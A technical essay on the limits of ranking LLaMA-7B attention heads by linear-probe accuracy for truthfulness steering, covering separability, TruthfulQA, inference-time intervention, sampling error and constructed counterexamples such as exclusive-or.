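# Why linear probes on attention heads can miss features that matter for behaviour

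## Attention heads, probes and what linear separability means

Linear probing of attention heads is a way to locate the parts of a language model that matter for a behaviour, such as giving true answers to questions. A researcher runs the model on labelled examples, records a short vector of numbers from each attention head, and trains one simple classifier per head to predict the label from that vector. The researcher then ranks the heads by how well their classifiers score and intervenes on the top few dozen to try to change the model's output. The method takes little compute, but it relies on two assumptions, either of which can be false. The first is that a simple classifier can extract the information if a head holds it, and the second is that a head holding the information is a good place to intervene.

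### From a head to the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a long vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for each token, as the layers update it, is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes this sum out in full.

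The smallest model in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) has 6.7 billion parameters, usually rounded to 7 billion. Its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, and each of its 32 layers has 32 attention heads. That makes 1,024 heads in total, with 128 numbers for each (4,096 divided by 32).

Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. A head multiplies every token's stream vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ of 128 numbers apiece. The dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token so far gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head's activation at token $t$ is the weighted average of the values:

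$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{128}}\right).$$

A fourth learned matrix, $W_O$, expands these 128 numbers to 4,096, and the layer adds the expanded outputs of all 32 heads to the stream.

Probing studies usually take $h$ at the last token, because that is the only position where a head can draw on the whole question and answer. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which ranked heads by probe accuracy in order to steer them, took $h$ after the weighted average and before $W_O$. Probing before or after $W_O$ makes little difference to a linear probe, because $W_O$ is linear. Unless it maps some direction to zero, any flat boundary among the 128-number vectors has a flat counterpart among the 4,096-number ones.

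### Probes and logistic regression

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations while leaving the model itself frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version as a tool for studying individual layers. For attention heads the standard choice is logistic regression, which converts an activation into the probability of a positive label:

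$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of 128 weights and $b$ is a single offset (Li and colleagues write the formula without the offset). Training adjusts them to minimise the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The predicted label changes where $p$ equals one half, which is the flat hyperplane $\theta \cdot h + b = 0$. The S-shaped curve of $\sigma$ affects the probability at a given distance from the hyperplane, but it does not bend the boundary. A linear probe can therefore give the 128 numbers any weights, but it cannot express a rule in which the weight of one number depends on the value of another.

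Barez and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious about such a probe's results. High accuracy may come from something that only correlates with the label, and a sufficiently flexible probe can fit noise. One safeguard is to train the same probe on a control task with random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. The difference is called the probe's selectivity. The case against linear head rankings starts from the ambiguity of low accuracy, which may mean either that the information is missing from the activation or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

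### Exact separability and separability by degree

Two sets of activations, one from positive examples and one from negative examples, are linearly separable if there is a vector $\theta$ and a number $b$ such that $\theta \cdot h + b$ is greater than zero for every activation $h$ in the positive set and less than zero for every $h$ in the negative set.

Equivalently, two finite sets of points are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not meet. The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages; in two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. If the hulls of two separable sets shared a point, the value of $\theta \cdot h + b$ there would be both an average of positive numbers and an average of negative numbers, which is impossible. If the hulls do not meet, the boundary can be drawn through the midpoint of the shortest segment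 between them, at a right angle to it. Separation can fail with as few as three points. If positive examples lie at −1 and 1 on a line and a negative example lies at 0, the negative example is inside the hull of the positive ones.

Exact separability also depends heavily on the number of points. If $N$ points in general position in $K$ dimensions are labelled by coin toss, and $K$ is large, a separating hyperplane almost certainly exists when $N$ is well below $2K$ and almost certainly does not when $N$ is well above it. For a head that outputs 128 numbers, the transition is at around 256 points. A probe with 150 training examples could therefore separate randomly labelled data without error, which is why researchers score probes on held-out examples.

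With thousands of examples, the two classes will usually overlap, and the yes-or-no definition stops being informative. Researchers then treat linear separability as a matter of degree. Alain and Bengio wrote that the "level of linear separability" rose from layer to layer in the networks they studied. In this sense, a head's separability is the accuracy of the best hyperplane. Logistic regression only approximates that accuracy, because it minimises the log loss above rather than the number of mistakes.

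A linear probe's accuracy depends on the labels as well as the activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small model of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 percent. The players alternate, so converting "mine" to "black" requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot make that conversion. A low score can therefore mean that the researcher chose an awkward label for something the model represents in a simple way.

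### Three things "behaviour-relevant" can mean

Calling a head behaviour-relevant can assert any of the following:

- Decodability: a probe can predict the behaviour from the head's activation.
- Use: the model's later computation depends on the head when it produces the behaviour.
- Control: changing the head's activation changes the behaviour.

Probe accuracy measures how well information can be decoded from activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that is merely represented from information that later computation uses, and recommends removing or altering the information to tell which kind it is.

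*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this gap in vision transformers that count objects in images. At the middle layers, patching the object tokens (swapping in activations from another image) flipped predictions, even though probes recovered little about the count from those tokens. At the final layer, probes recovered the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. Ranking these tokens by probe accuracy would therefore have favoured the final-layer tokens over the middle-layer tokens that affected the prediction.

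Language models show at least half of the same pattern. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposes activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. It then ranks the features twice, by their alignment with a probe's weights and by how strongly they affect the model's preference between answering True and False. Perturbing the features that ranked high only for the probe changed the probe's output but not the model's answer. Some features ranked high on both lists, and perturbing those changed both. A probe's weights are therefore some guide to behaviour, but they can't be used to distinguish the features that affect the model's answer from those that affect only the probe.

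Changing information inside a model also doesn't reliably show whether the model normally uses it. If a researcher deletes a piece of information and the behaviour survives, the model may still have been using that information before the deletion, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, another pathway may have supplied a copy. Conversely, a large change to a head's activations may alter the output through a pathway that the model never uses in ordinary computation.

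*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into actions, distinguishes "weak" from "strong" decodability. A feature is strongly decodable if a probe for it still works, without retraining, after the experimenter alters the inputs on which the feature depends. Success on held-out examples of the same kind shows only weak decodability, which is what a standard ranking of attention heads measures.

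### Steering

The usual test of control is steering: adding a fixed vector to an activation while the model runs. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, whose method scores heads with a learned discrete code instead of a linear probe, write the operation for each selected head as

$$\hat h_t = h_t + \epsilon\, v, \qquad v = \mu_+ - \mu_-,$$

where $\mu_+$ is the head's average activation on positive examples, $\mu_-$ its average on negative ones, and $\epsilon$ the strength of the push. This $v$ is the mean-difference vector. It need not point the same way as the probe's weights $\theta$, because $\theta$ takes account of how widely the classes spread in each direction and $v$ ignores the spread altogether.

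Lee and colleagues note that the literature treats "a linear probe can measure the concept" and "adding a vector can modify the concept" as two distinct hypotheses. *Representation Without Control* (2026) regards steering as a stronger causal test than readout alone. Steering is still an imperfect test, because a vector that works on one dataset may fail on another, and a null result may reflect a badly chosen vector or strength even when the head was a sensible choice.

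### TruthfulQA, MC1 and AUC

Li and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both tried to steer models towards truthfulness, and both measured it on *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, designed to draw out popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. The best model Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58 percent of questions, compared with 94 percent for a human participant. To train probes, Li and colleagues rearranged the benchmark into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labelled true or false.

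MC1 is a multiple-choice score on this benchmark. Each question has one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones, and MC1 is the share of questions on which the model assigns the highest probability to the correct answer. Random guessing would score about 17 to 20 percent. Zhan and colleagues report 25.46 percent for the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA without steering, so an intervention has plenty of room to improve the score.

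AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a classifier's performance, whereas MC1 measures the model's output. Researchers can use AUC instead of accuracy to rank heads. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if a probe gives three true answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false answers 0.5 and 0.3, the true answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The calculation doesn't use a cut-off. If a linear classifier has an AUC of exactly 1, the two classes are linearly separable on those examples, but a nonlinear classifier can reach 1 even when they are not.

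A classifier can get a respectable AUC on TruthfulQA from surface features alone. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, without using the questions. On the benchmark's newer two-choice version, it distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9 percent accuracy and an AUC of 0.715, and most of that performance came from negation. An attention head that encodes little more than the word "not" could therefore rank fairly high for truthfulness.

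That newer version dates from 2025. In *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, the benchmark's creators explained that a model shown all the old options at once could look for the odd one out. They found little sign that models had done so and thought past results were probably valid.

### The claim at issue

Zhan and colleagues object to ranking attention heads with linear probes because "behavior-related features are often entangled and may not be linearly separable", which they think limits what linear probing can find. Entanglement and a lack of linear separability are different properties, and only the second would hurt a linear probe.

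Features are entangled when they share activation dimensions, so that no single coordinate carries one of them alone. For example, take two features $a$ and $b$, each either −1 or 1, and an activation with coordinates $a+b$ and $a-b$. Both coordinates mix the features, but their sum is $2a$, so logistic regression can separate the two values of $a$ without error. The three points on a line show the reverse case. Their one coordinate carries only one feature, so nothing is entangled, but no hyperplane separates the classes because the positive examples lie at both extremes.

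So entanglement can hide a feature from someone who inspects coordinates one at a time, but logistic regression uses all the coordinates together. Superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, makes entanglement unavoidable. It also adds interference between features, which may lower a linear probe's accuracy without reducing it to chance.

Inseparability is the more serious half of the objection, and there is some reason to expect it. Lee and colleagues collect cases in which language models represent things along curves, including the days of the week on a circle. A linear probe can still work on a curved representation, depending on the label. A straight line across the circle can separate Saturday and Sunday from the working days, but no straight line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. The same survey lists truthfulness among the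 features for which earlier work found linear representations in Llama 2 models, although it sorts those findings by layer and not by head. Whether truthfulness is linearly separable within a single head remains an empirical question. A ranking by linear accuracy cannot answer it, because a head with no information about truth may score as low as a head whose information no hyperplane can separate.

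## Ranking the heads of LLaMA-7B by truthfulness with logistic regression

The practice of ranking heads by probe accuracy comes from inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. They had found that classifiers trained on LLaMA-7B's activations could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model gave true answers itself. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because random guessing would classify half the answers correctly but wouldn't help the model write a true one. Still, the gap suggested that the model had information about truth that its answers didn't reflect, and that shifting the right activations might lead it to use that information.

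### From labelled answers to 48 heads

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take the 5,918 labelled question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, which has an average of 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones per question.
2. Run the model on each pair and record the 128 numbers that each head outputs at the last token.
3. Split the pairs at random, four to one, into about 4,734 for training and 1,184 for validation. Fit one logistic regression per head, 1,024 in all.
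4. Rank the heads by accuracy on the validation pairs and keep the top $K$.
5. While the model writes an answer, add a fixed vector to the activation of each selected head, at every new token.

The added vector has a length that depends on the head:

$$\hat h_t = h_t + \alpha\,\sigma\,\hat v.$$

Here $\hat v$ is a unit-length direction and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. The strength $\alpha$ is the same for all the heads, so it shifts each head's activations by the same number of that head's standard deviations. Since the vector never changes, a user can write it into the model's bias terms once and run the edited model without extra computation.

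Li and colleagues chose $K = 48$ heads, less than 5 percent of the total, and a steering strength of $\alpha = 15$ after trying a range of values on 81 questions. For the main tests, they divided the benchmark's questions into halves, chose heads and vectors on one half, measured the effect on the other, and then swapped. They split each half four to one into training and validation sets, so the rankings that decided where to steer used only about 590 validation pairs.

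### What the probes found

The probe on the best head, the 18th in the 14th layer, classified 83.3 percent of the validation pairs correctly. Many heads in every layer did no better than chance, a few in each layer stood out, and most of the good ones were in the early to middle layers. Li and colleagues give chance as 50 percent, but false answers outnumber true ones, so a probe that labelled everything false would score about 56 percent. Probes that scored in the high fifties may therefore have learned only the proportions of the two labels.

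Li and colleagues also trained one probe on the outputs of all 1,024 heads together. It reached 84.4 percent accuracy, only 1.1 points more than the best single head. This may be because many heads carry much the same information, so combining them adds little. The joint probe may also have overfit. It has 131,072 inputs and fewer than 5,000 training examples, so it could almost certainly separate the training set under any labelling, and the heads may jointly contain more information than its accuracy reflects. The probes for single heads are much less prone to overfitting because they have about 37 training examples for each of their 128 weights.

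After training a probe with weights $\theta$ on a head, Li and colleagues trained a second probe whose weights had to be at a right angle to $\theta$. It still beat chance, and they concluded that truth occupies a subspace and not just a single direction. The result does not require that conclusion, because a second probe can also beat chance when the classes differ along only one line. Suppose the two classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (which describes how widely the activations spread in each direction) and differ only in their means, by a vector $v$. For normally distributed classes, the best probe weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}v$, which usually points in a somewhat different direction from $v$. Part of $v$ is then at a right angle to the weights, and a second probe will pick up that part.

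### Which vector to add, and where

The probe ranks the heads, and its weights also give an obvious direction for steering. Li and colleagues compared that direction with the mean-difference vector and with random directions, using the best strength for each. They also compared steering the top heads with steering every head, and with steering individual coordinates. They chose the coordinates with the largest weights in the joint probe, taking the same number as 48 heads contain.

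The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that always replies "I have no comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness alone. Fine-tuned GPT-3 models graded the answers. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the intervention moved the model's next-token probabilities.

| Vector added | Where | True and informative (%) | True (%) | Multiple choice (%) | KL |
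|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 0 |
| Random | Top heads | 31.2 | 32.3 | 25.8 | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | Top heads | 34.8 | 36.3 | 27.0 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | Top heads | 42.3 | 45.1 | 28.8 | 0.27 |
| Mean difference | All heads | 35.4 | 37.1 | 28.3 | 0.08 |
| Mean difference | Top coordinates | 39.2 | 55.3 | 28.7 | 1.95 |

Steering with the mean-difference vector gained 11.8 points over the unsteered model, while steering with the probe's own weights gained 4.3. Moving along the weights is the quickest way to change the probe's output, but it did much less to change the model's answers. Li and colleagues inferred that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. The method selects a head because one direction in it classifies well, but then pushes the head in a different direction.

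The comparison of sites favours whole heads, though less decisively. Steering single coordinates produced the most truthful answers, 55.3 percent, but dividing the main score by the truthfulness score shows that only about 71 percent of its answers were informative, against 94 percent when steering the top heads. Its KL divergence was also seven times as large. On multiple choice, the three ways of choosing sites scored within half a point of one another. Li and colleagues also report that the main score had a standard deviation of 0.0495 over five runs with the mean-difference vector in the top heads. If that is a fraction, as seems likely, it is about 5 points, more than the 3.1 points separating heads from coordinates.

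These comparisons show that steering 48 heads with accurate probes works better than steering all 1,024, but not whether probe accuracy is a good way to choose the heads. Testing that would also require steering 48 heads chosen at random or by some other score. The gain could come partly from disturbing fewer heads, which allows each to be steered more strongly. The best $\alpha$ was 20 for the selected heads and 5 for all of them.

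### Why a linear probe is a reasonable choice

Three arguments support logistic regression over something more flexible, and the first concerns how the rest of the model receives a head's output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a channel that layers read from and write to by linear maps. A head writes through its fixed matrix $W_O$, and a later component starts by taking weighted sums of the stream. If one of those sums uses the weights $u$, the head's contribution to it (setting aside the normalisation that rescales the stream before each layer) is

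$$u \cdot (W_O h) = (W_O^{\top} u) \cdot h,$$

which is a weighted sum of the head's 128 numbers. A linear probe computes exactly this kind of quantity. High accuracy therefore means that a single later neuron could obtain the label from the head in one step, if its weights happened to point the right way.

Secondly, a weak probe cannot do the model's work for it. A large neural network trained on activations that merely record the words of an answer might learn to judge the answer's truth by itself, and a ranking based on such a network would reward heads for copying words. A weighted sum can't perform much of that computation, so a high score has to come mostly from information that the model has already put into a convenient form. (The convenient form may still be something that only accompanies truth, such as the presence of a negation.)

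For steering, the most important argument for a linear probe is that the intervention is linear too. ITI adds the same vector to a head's activation for every input, so it shifts all the activations by the same amount. In the earlier example, with positive examples at −1 and 1 and negative ones at 0, the difference between the class means is zero, so ITI has no vector to add. Another vector would not help much, because a shift of 1 moves the negative examples to 1 but also moves the positive examples at −1 to 0, where the negative ones had been. A nonlinear probe would separate these examples perfectly, but ITI still could not use this head to steer the model.

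Later layers also compute nonlinear functions of the residual stream. After each attention layer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes weighted sums of the stream, passes them through a nonlinear function and combines the results. Two neurons with the common rectified linear activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, can compute $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x) = |x|$, which distinguishes −1 and 1 from 0. Attention is also nonlinear, because its scores multiply one weighted sum of the stream by another. The model can therefore use information that no hyperplane separates. Elhage and colleagues mostly analysed models without MLP layers, and they call this omission a major weakness of their work.

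The reply answers the first argument but barely addresses the third. Linear accuracy is a sensible way to choose heads for someone who has already decided to add a constant vector, but it doesn't reliably show which heads the model relies on. A head can feed a nonlinear computation in the next layer even when logistic regression on its output does no better than chance.

### What the ranking takes for granted

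Using validation accuracy to choose where to intervene involves several assumptions:

- The heads that matter for truthfulness present it in a form that a hyperplane can separate.
- A head from which truth is easier to decode has a larger effect on the answer when steered.
- Each head can be scored alone. A ranking of single heads misses information that two heads carry only in combination, and it may fill the top 48 places with near-copies of one signal.
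- The information is concentrated in a few heads.
- What a head outputs after the last word of a finished answer is a guide to what it should output earlier. The probe sees the end of an answer that a person wrote, whereas the intervention acts at every token while the model is still composing its own.
- The accuracies are precise enough, and far enough apart, to put the heads in order.

Whether a few heads hold most of the signal depends on the property being probed. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL) (2026)* examined calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its correctness, by training a small neural network on each of a model's 960 heads. The top 48 heads accounted for 15.8 percent of the total predictive signal, and reaching 80 percent took 526 heads. Those 48 are 5 percent of the heads, so they held about three times an equal share, which is only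 mild concentration. However, the total adds up the scores of heads that may duplicate one another, so the top 48 could contain more than 15.8 percent of the distinct information.

### Sampling error, and the best of 1,024 scores

An accuracy measured on a finite validation set has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the true accuracy and $n$ the number of validation pairs. For $p = 0.833$ and $n = 1{,}184$ this is 1.1 percentage points. With the 590 or so pairs behind the rankings that Li and colleagues used for steering, it rises to 1.5 points.

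Both figures are probably too low. The formula treats the pairs as independent, but each question contributes about seven of them, and a head that does well on one answer to a question will often do well on the others. Li and colleagues also describe the first split as a random division of pairs. If answers to the same question landed on both sides of the split, a probe could classify some of them correctly because they closely paraphrase answers in its training set, which would raise the 83.3 percent.

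Choosing the head with the highest validation accuracy biases that accuracy upward, because the top head usually ranks first partly through real ability and partly because the validation set happened to suit it. If none of the 1,024 heads had any information about truth and their errors were independent, each score would vary around chance with a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the highest would on average be about 3.2 standard errors, or nearly 5 points, above chance. The bias also affects good heads. If ten heads all had a true accuracy of 82 percent, the best of them would be expected to score about 83.7. In practice all the probes are scored on the same validation pairs, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. An unbiased estimate of the top head's accuracy requires a third set of examples that was not used to choose it.

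This bias cannot explain 83.3 percent, which is far above what luck would produce from uninformative heads. It matters more for the order of heads with similar scores. *IBM's Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a notebook that reruns the method on LLaMA-7B, lists the ten best heads. The first scores 79.7 percent, and the next nine score between 77.2 and 76.2. With a fifth of the notebook's 5,791 pairs held out, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, so the order from second to tenth place is close to arbitrary. The cut-off at rank 48 probably falls among heads that are just as hard to tell apart.

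The head that Li and colleagues ranked first is not in IBM's top ten, whether layers and heads are counted from zero or from one. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a drop in accuracy from 83.3 percent to below 76.2 percent. Implementation details, such as how the examples are split, must also affect the ranking.

If the task is too easy, the ranking can fail because many heads tie for the top score. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering methods, applied ITI to Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads. One aim was to make the model follow simple constraints, such as writing in lower case, without being told to. The positive prompts contained the instruction and the negative prompts did not. On 40 validation examples, between 643 and 745 heads scored 100 percent, depending on the constraint, so the rule for breaking ties determined which 48 the method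 steered. With so few examples, one mistake lowers a head's score by 2.5 points. A larger validation set might break some of the ties, but the main problem is that a head only has to encode the wording of the instruction to score 100 percent.

### The ranking in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the procedure, often as one part of a newer method. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) presents IBM's steering toolkit, which divides activation steering into an estimator that learns a vector, a selector that determines where to apply it, a transform that applies it and a gate that controls when. The toolkit's version of ITI trains a probe on every head, and the selector takes the $K$ heads whose probes are most accurate.

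In IBM's notebook, steering 48 heads raises the multiple-choice score MC1 from 27.5 to 34.0 percent. That is twice the gain Li and colleagues found, but the notebook uses 797 of the 817 questions to choose the heads and vectors and then tests on all 817. Much of the improvement may therefore not carry over to new questions.

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks heads by the accuracy of a linear probe, as ITI does, but adds a different vector. Within each head, it clusters the activations of true and false answers separately, then pairs each false cluster with a true one. At each token, it picks the pair that suits the current activation and adds the vector between the two clusters. Across six models, one version of IDEEA raised the product of truthfulness and informativeness by an average of 34.2 percent relative to the unsteered model, while ITI raised it by 16.2 percent. On Llama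 2 7B, ITI lowered the product from 0.567 to 0.509, while IDEEA raised it to 0.785. The improvement over ITI suggests that heads with accurate probes can respond well to a better vector, but it doesn't show that they were the best heads to choose.

Wang and colleagues justify the ranking by arguing that a head near chance "has no meaningful representation of the concept". This inference seems to conflict with their premise that the activations for one concept fall into several separate regions. A hyperplane may be unable to separate two classes arranged like that, so a head could score near chance because of the structure IDEEA is designed to exploit. They also point out that training and validation accuracies agree closely, which is good evidence that the probes have not overfitted but not evidence about whether the heads affect the output.

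Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, removed the mismatch between the direction that earns a head its place and the direction of the push. They score each site by how well the mean-difference vector itself classifies. With $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ as the class averages, their classifier labels an activation $h$ positive when

$$\left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ + \mu_-)\right)\cdot(\mu_+ - \mu_-) > 0.$$

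Expanding the squared distances shows that this inequality holds exactly when $h$ is closer to $\mu_+$ than to $\mu_-$, so the rule assigns each activation to the class with the nearer average. Only the two averages are fitted to the data, which leaves less room for overfitting. The rule is also stricter than logistic regression, because it cannot compensate for noise that spreads both classes widely along the line between their averages. A head that needs such compensation will rank lower. That may be an advantage for steering, but the score is still linear and does not capture curved structure.

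Torop and colleagues applied this score to the queries and values inside each head as well as to its output. In all eight combinations of two models and four datasets, probes reached high accuracy on a larger share of the query and value spaces than of the head outputs. Ranking only the outputs therefore misses many places where a linear probe can detect a concept.

Steering the values adds the same vector to each of them, which shifts the head's output by that vector because the attention weights sum to one. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, steering the values made 83.1 percent of TruthfulQA answers both true and informative, compared with 67.1 percent for ITI and 46.1 percent without steering. On Gemma 2 9B, it raised the score from 67.5 to 82.7 percent, while ITI left it unchanged. Both methods add a constant vector to head outputs, but they differ in which heads they select and which vectors they add,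 and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. But some of the effective sites may be heads that a ranking of outputs would have placed low, because a head's value can score high at the last token even if the head attends little to that token and its output hardly reflects the concept.

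## Constructed examples in which the linear ranking is right or wrong

Whether a linear ranking orders heads correctly depends on how true and false examples are arranged in each head's activation space. The results can be calculated exactly for four constructed heads whose activations have two numbers each instead of 128. For each head, half the examples are true ($y=1$) and half are false ($y=-1$), and some rule recovers the label without error. A ranking by decodability should therefore tie all four for first place, but logistic regression recovers the label from only one of them.

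### Harmless mixing

The first head's activation is $(y+n,\ n)$, where $n$ is a nuisance unrelated to the label, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. In the first coordinate, the noise is ten times the size of the label, and the second coordinate contains only the nuisance. But subtracting the second from the first leaves exactly $y$, so the weights $(1,-1)$ classify every example correctly. Logistic regression finds these weights, and the head ranks at the top. The same approach works for other proportions of label and nuisance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* gives the general form, with coordinates $ay+d_1n$ and $d_2n$. Weights proportional to $(d_2,-d_1)$ cancel the nuisance and leave a multiple of $y$, as long as $a$ and $d_2$ are not zero.

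The second coordinate is a suppressor variable, which improves a prediction without being predictive itself. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects blood pressure for age. The paper also shows that a linear model can give a suppressor an arbitrarily large weight. If the second coordinate here were $n/10$, the weights would be $(1,-10)$. Li and colleagues used the size of the probe weights to choose which single coordinates to steer, so they could have picked some that contain no information about truth.

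A classifier built from the class averages does badly on the same head. The averages are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so the mean-difference vector is $v=(2,0)$, and the classifier uses only the sign of $y+n$. That sign is correct about 54 percent of the time. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, correct for the spread of the data. They subtract each class's average from its own activations, compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of what remains, and classify centred activations by the sign of

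$$v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h \quad\text{instead of}\quad v^{\top}h.$$

$\Sigma^{-1}v$ gives the best probe weights for normally distributed classes that share $\Sigma$. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction when $\Sigma$ is invertible. In the constructed head, $\Sigma$ is not invertible because $n$ moves both coordinates by the same amount, but adding a little independent noise to each coordinate makes it invertible. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the corrected weights are proportional to $(100.25,-100)$ and classify 92 percent of examples correctly, while the uncorrected vector still classifies 54 percent correctly.

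For steering, however, the uncorrected mean-difference vector is ideal. Adding $(2,0)$ to $(-1+n,\ n)$ gives $(1+n,\ n)$, the head's output for a true example with the same nuisance. Adding the probe weights $(1,-1)$ also crosses the boundary, but it lowers $n$ by 1, and in a real head $n$ might be another feature that the model uses. DISCO selects heads by how well the mean-difference vector classifies, so this head would score 54 percent and probably be rejected.

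Marks and Tegmark found that the two kinds of vector also differ in LLaMA-13B. They derived truth directions from statements about city locations and their negations, then added the directions to the residual stream while the model judged Spanish–English translations. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. The mean-difference direction scored 0.95 and the logistic regression direction 0.66. For making true statements look false, the scores were 1.41 and 0.58.

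### Exclusive-or

The second head produces four equally common activations, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and an example is true when the product of the coordinates is 1. This is the exclusive-or pattern, in which the label depends only on whether the two coordinates have the same sign. Negation is a natural example if the first coordinate records whether a city and a country belong together, and the second records whether the sentence affirms or denies that they do. The two true combinations are then illustrated by "Zagreb is in Croatia" and "Zagreb is not in Japan".

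No line classifies all four points correctly, because the segment between the true points crosses the segment between the false ones. The best line separates one point from the other three, for example by labelling only $(1,1)$ as true, and classifies 75 percent correctly. Logistic regression does not find even this line, because both class averages are $(0,0)$. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for deleting a concept from a model's activations, proves that when the class averages are equal, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than a constant, for any convex loss, including the log loss. Conversely, if a constant is optimal under the log loss, the class averages must be equal.

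For the first half of the proof, note that the loss is a convex function of the score $\theta\cdot h+b$, so the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that class's average score. If the classes have the same average $h$, they also have the same average score, and a probe that outputs that score for every example does at least as well as the original.

Logistic regression on the exclusive-or head therefore ends with zero weights, assigns every example a probability of one half, and is right 50 percent of the time. The line that gets 75 percent has a higher log loss because the one point it misclassifies is far from the boundary. With the score $h_1+h_2-1$ and a boundary at zero, the three correctly classified points score 1 or −1 and the misclassified point scores −3, so the average log loss is about 1.00, compared with 0.69 for the constant prediction. Ranking by AUC would not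 help either, because $h$ and $-h$ are equally common within each class, which gives every linear score an AUC of exactly 0.5.

These figures assume perfectly balanced data. In a finite sample, the four groups differ slightly in size, and the fitted weights and offset take small values that depend on chance. Accuracy on the four points may then be 25, 50 or 75 percent, averaging about 50 percent across samples.

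Language models seem to handle the exclusive-or that negation creates by computing an additional feature. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a direction to affirmative statements in the residual stream of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. This direction had an AUC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. A second direction, the sum of the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, had an AUC of 0.954 on negated statements. *Truth is Universal* (2024) had already reported a two-dimensional subspace in which a linear boundary separates true from false statements of both kinds.

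In LLaMA-13B, Marks and Tegmark compared the direction from false to true city statements with the direction from false to true negations of those statements. The two directions were opposite at layer 8 and at right angles by layer 10, which would fit a truth feature emerging between those layers.

All these measurements come from the residual stream, so a single head at an earlier layer could still encode the two factors without their product. A classifier that multiplied the head's coordinates would predict truth perfectly, but it would be doing a calculation that the model does only later. The head matters to truthfulness if later layers use the two factors, though it is debatable whether the head itself represents truth.

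### A ring around a disc

In the third head, true examples lie evenly around a circle of radius 3, and false examples fill a disc of radius 1 at its centre. Both class averages are again $(0,0)$, so logistic regression is at chance. The most accurate line runs close to the edge of the disc. It correctly classifies almost all the false examples and the 39 percent of true examples that lie beyond it, for an accuracy of about 70 percent. Squared distance from the centre, $h_1^2+h_2^2$, separates the classes completely because it is 9 for every true example and at most 1 for every false one.

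There is less evidence for this pattern in language models than for reversals under negation. Lee and colleagues list one study that found concentric representations, but these encoded token positions in a recurrent network, an older design without attention heads.

### A truth direction that reverses

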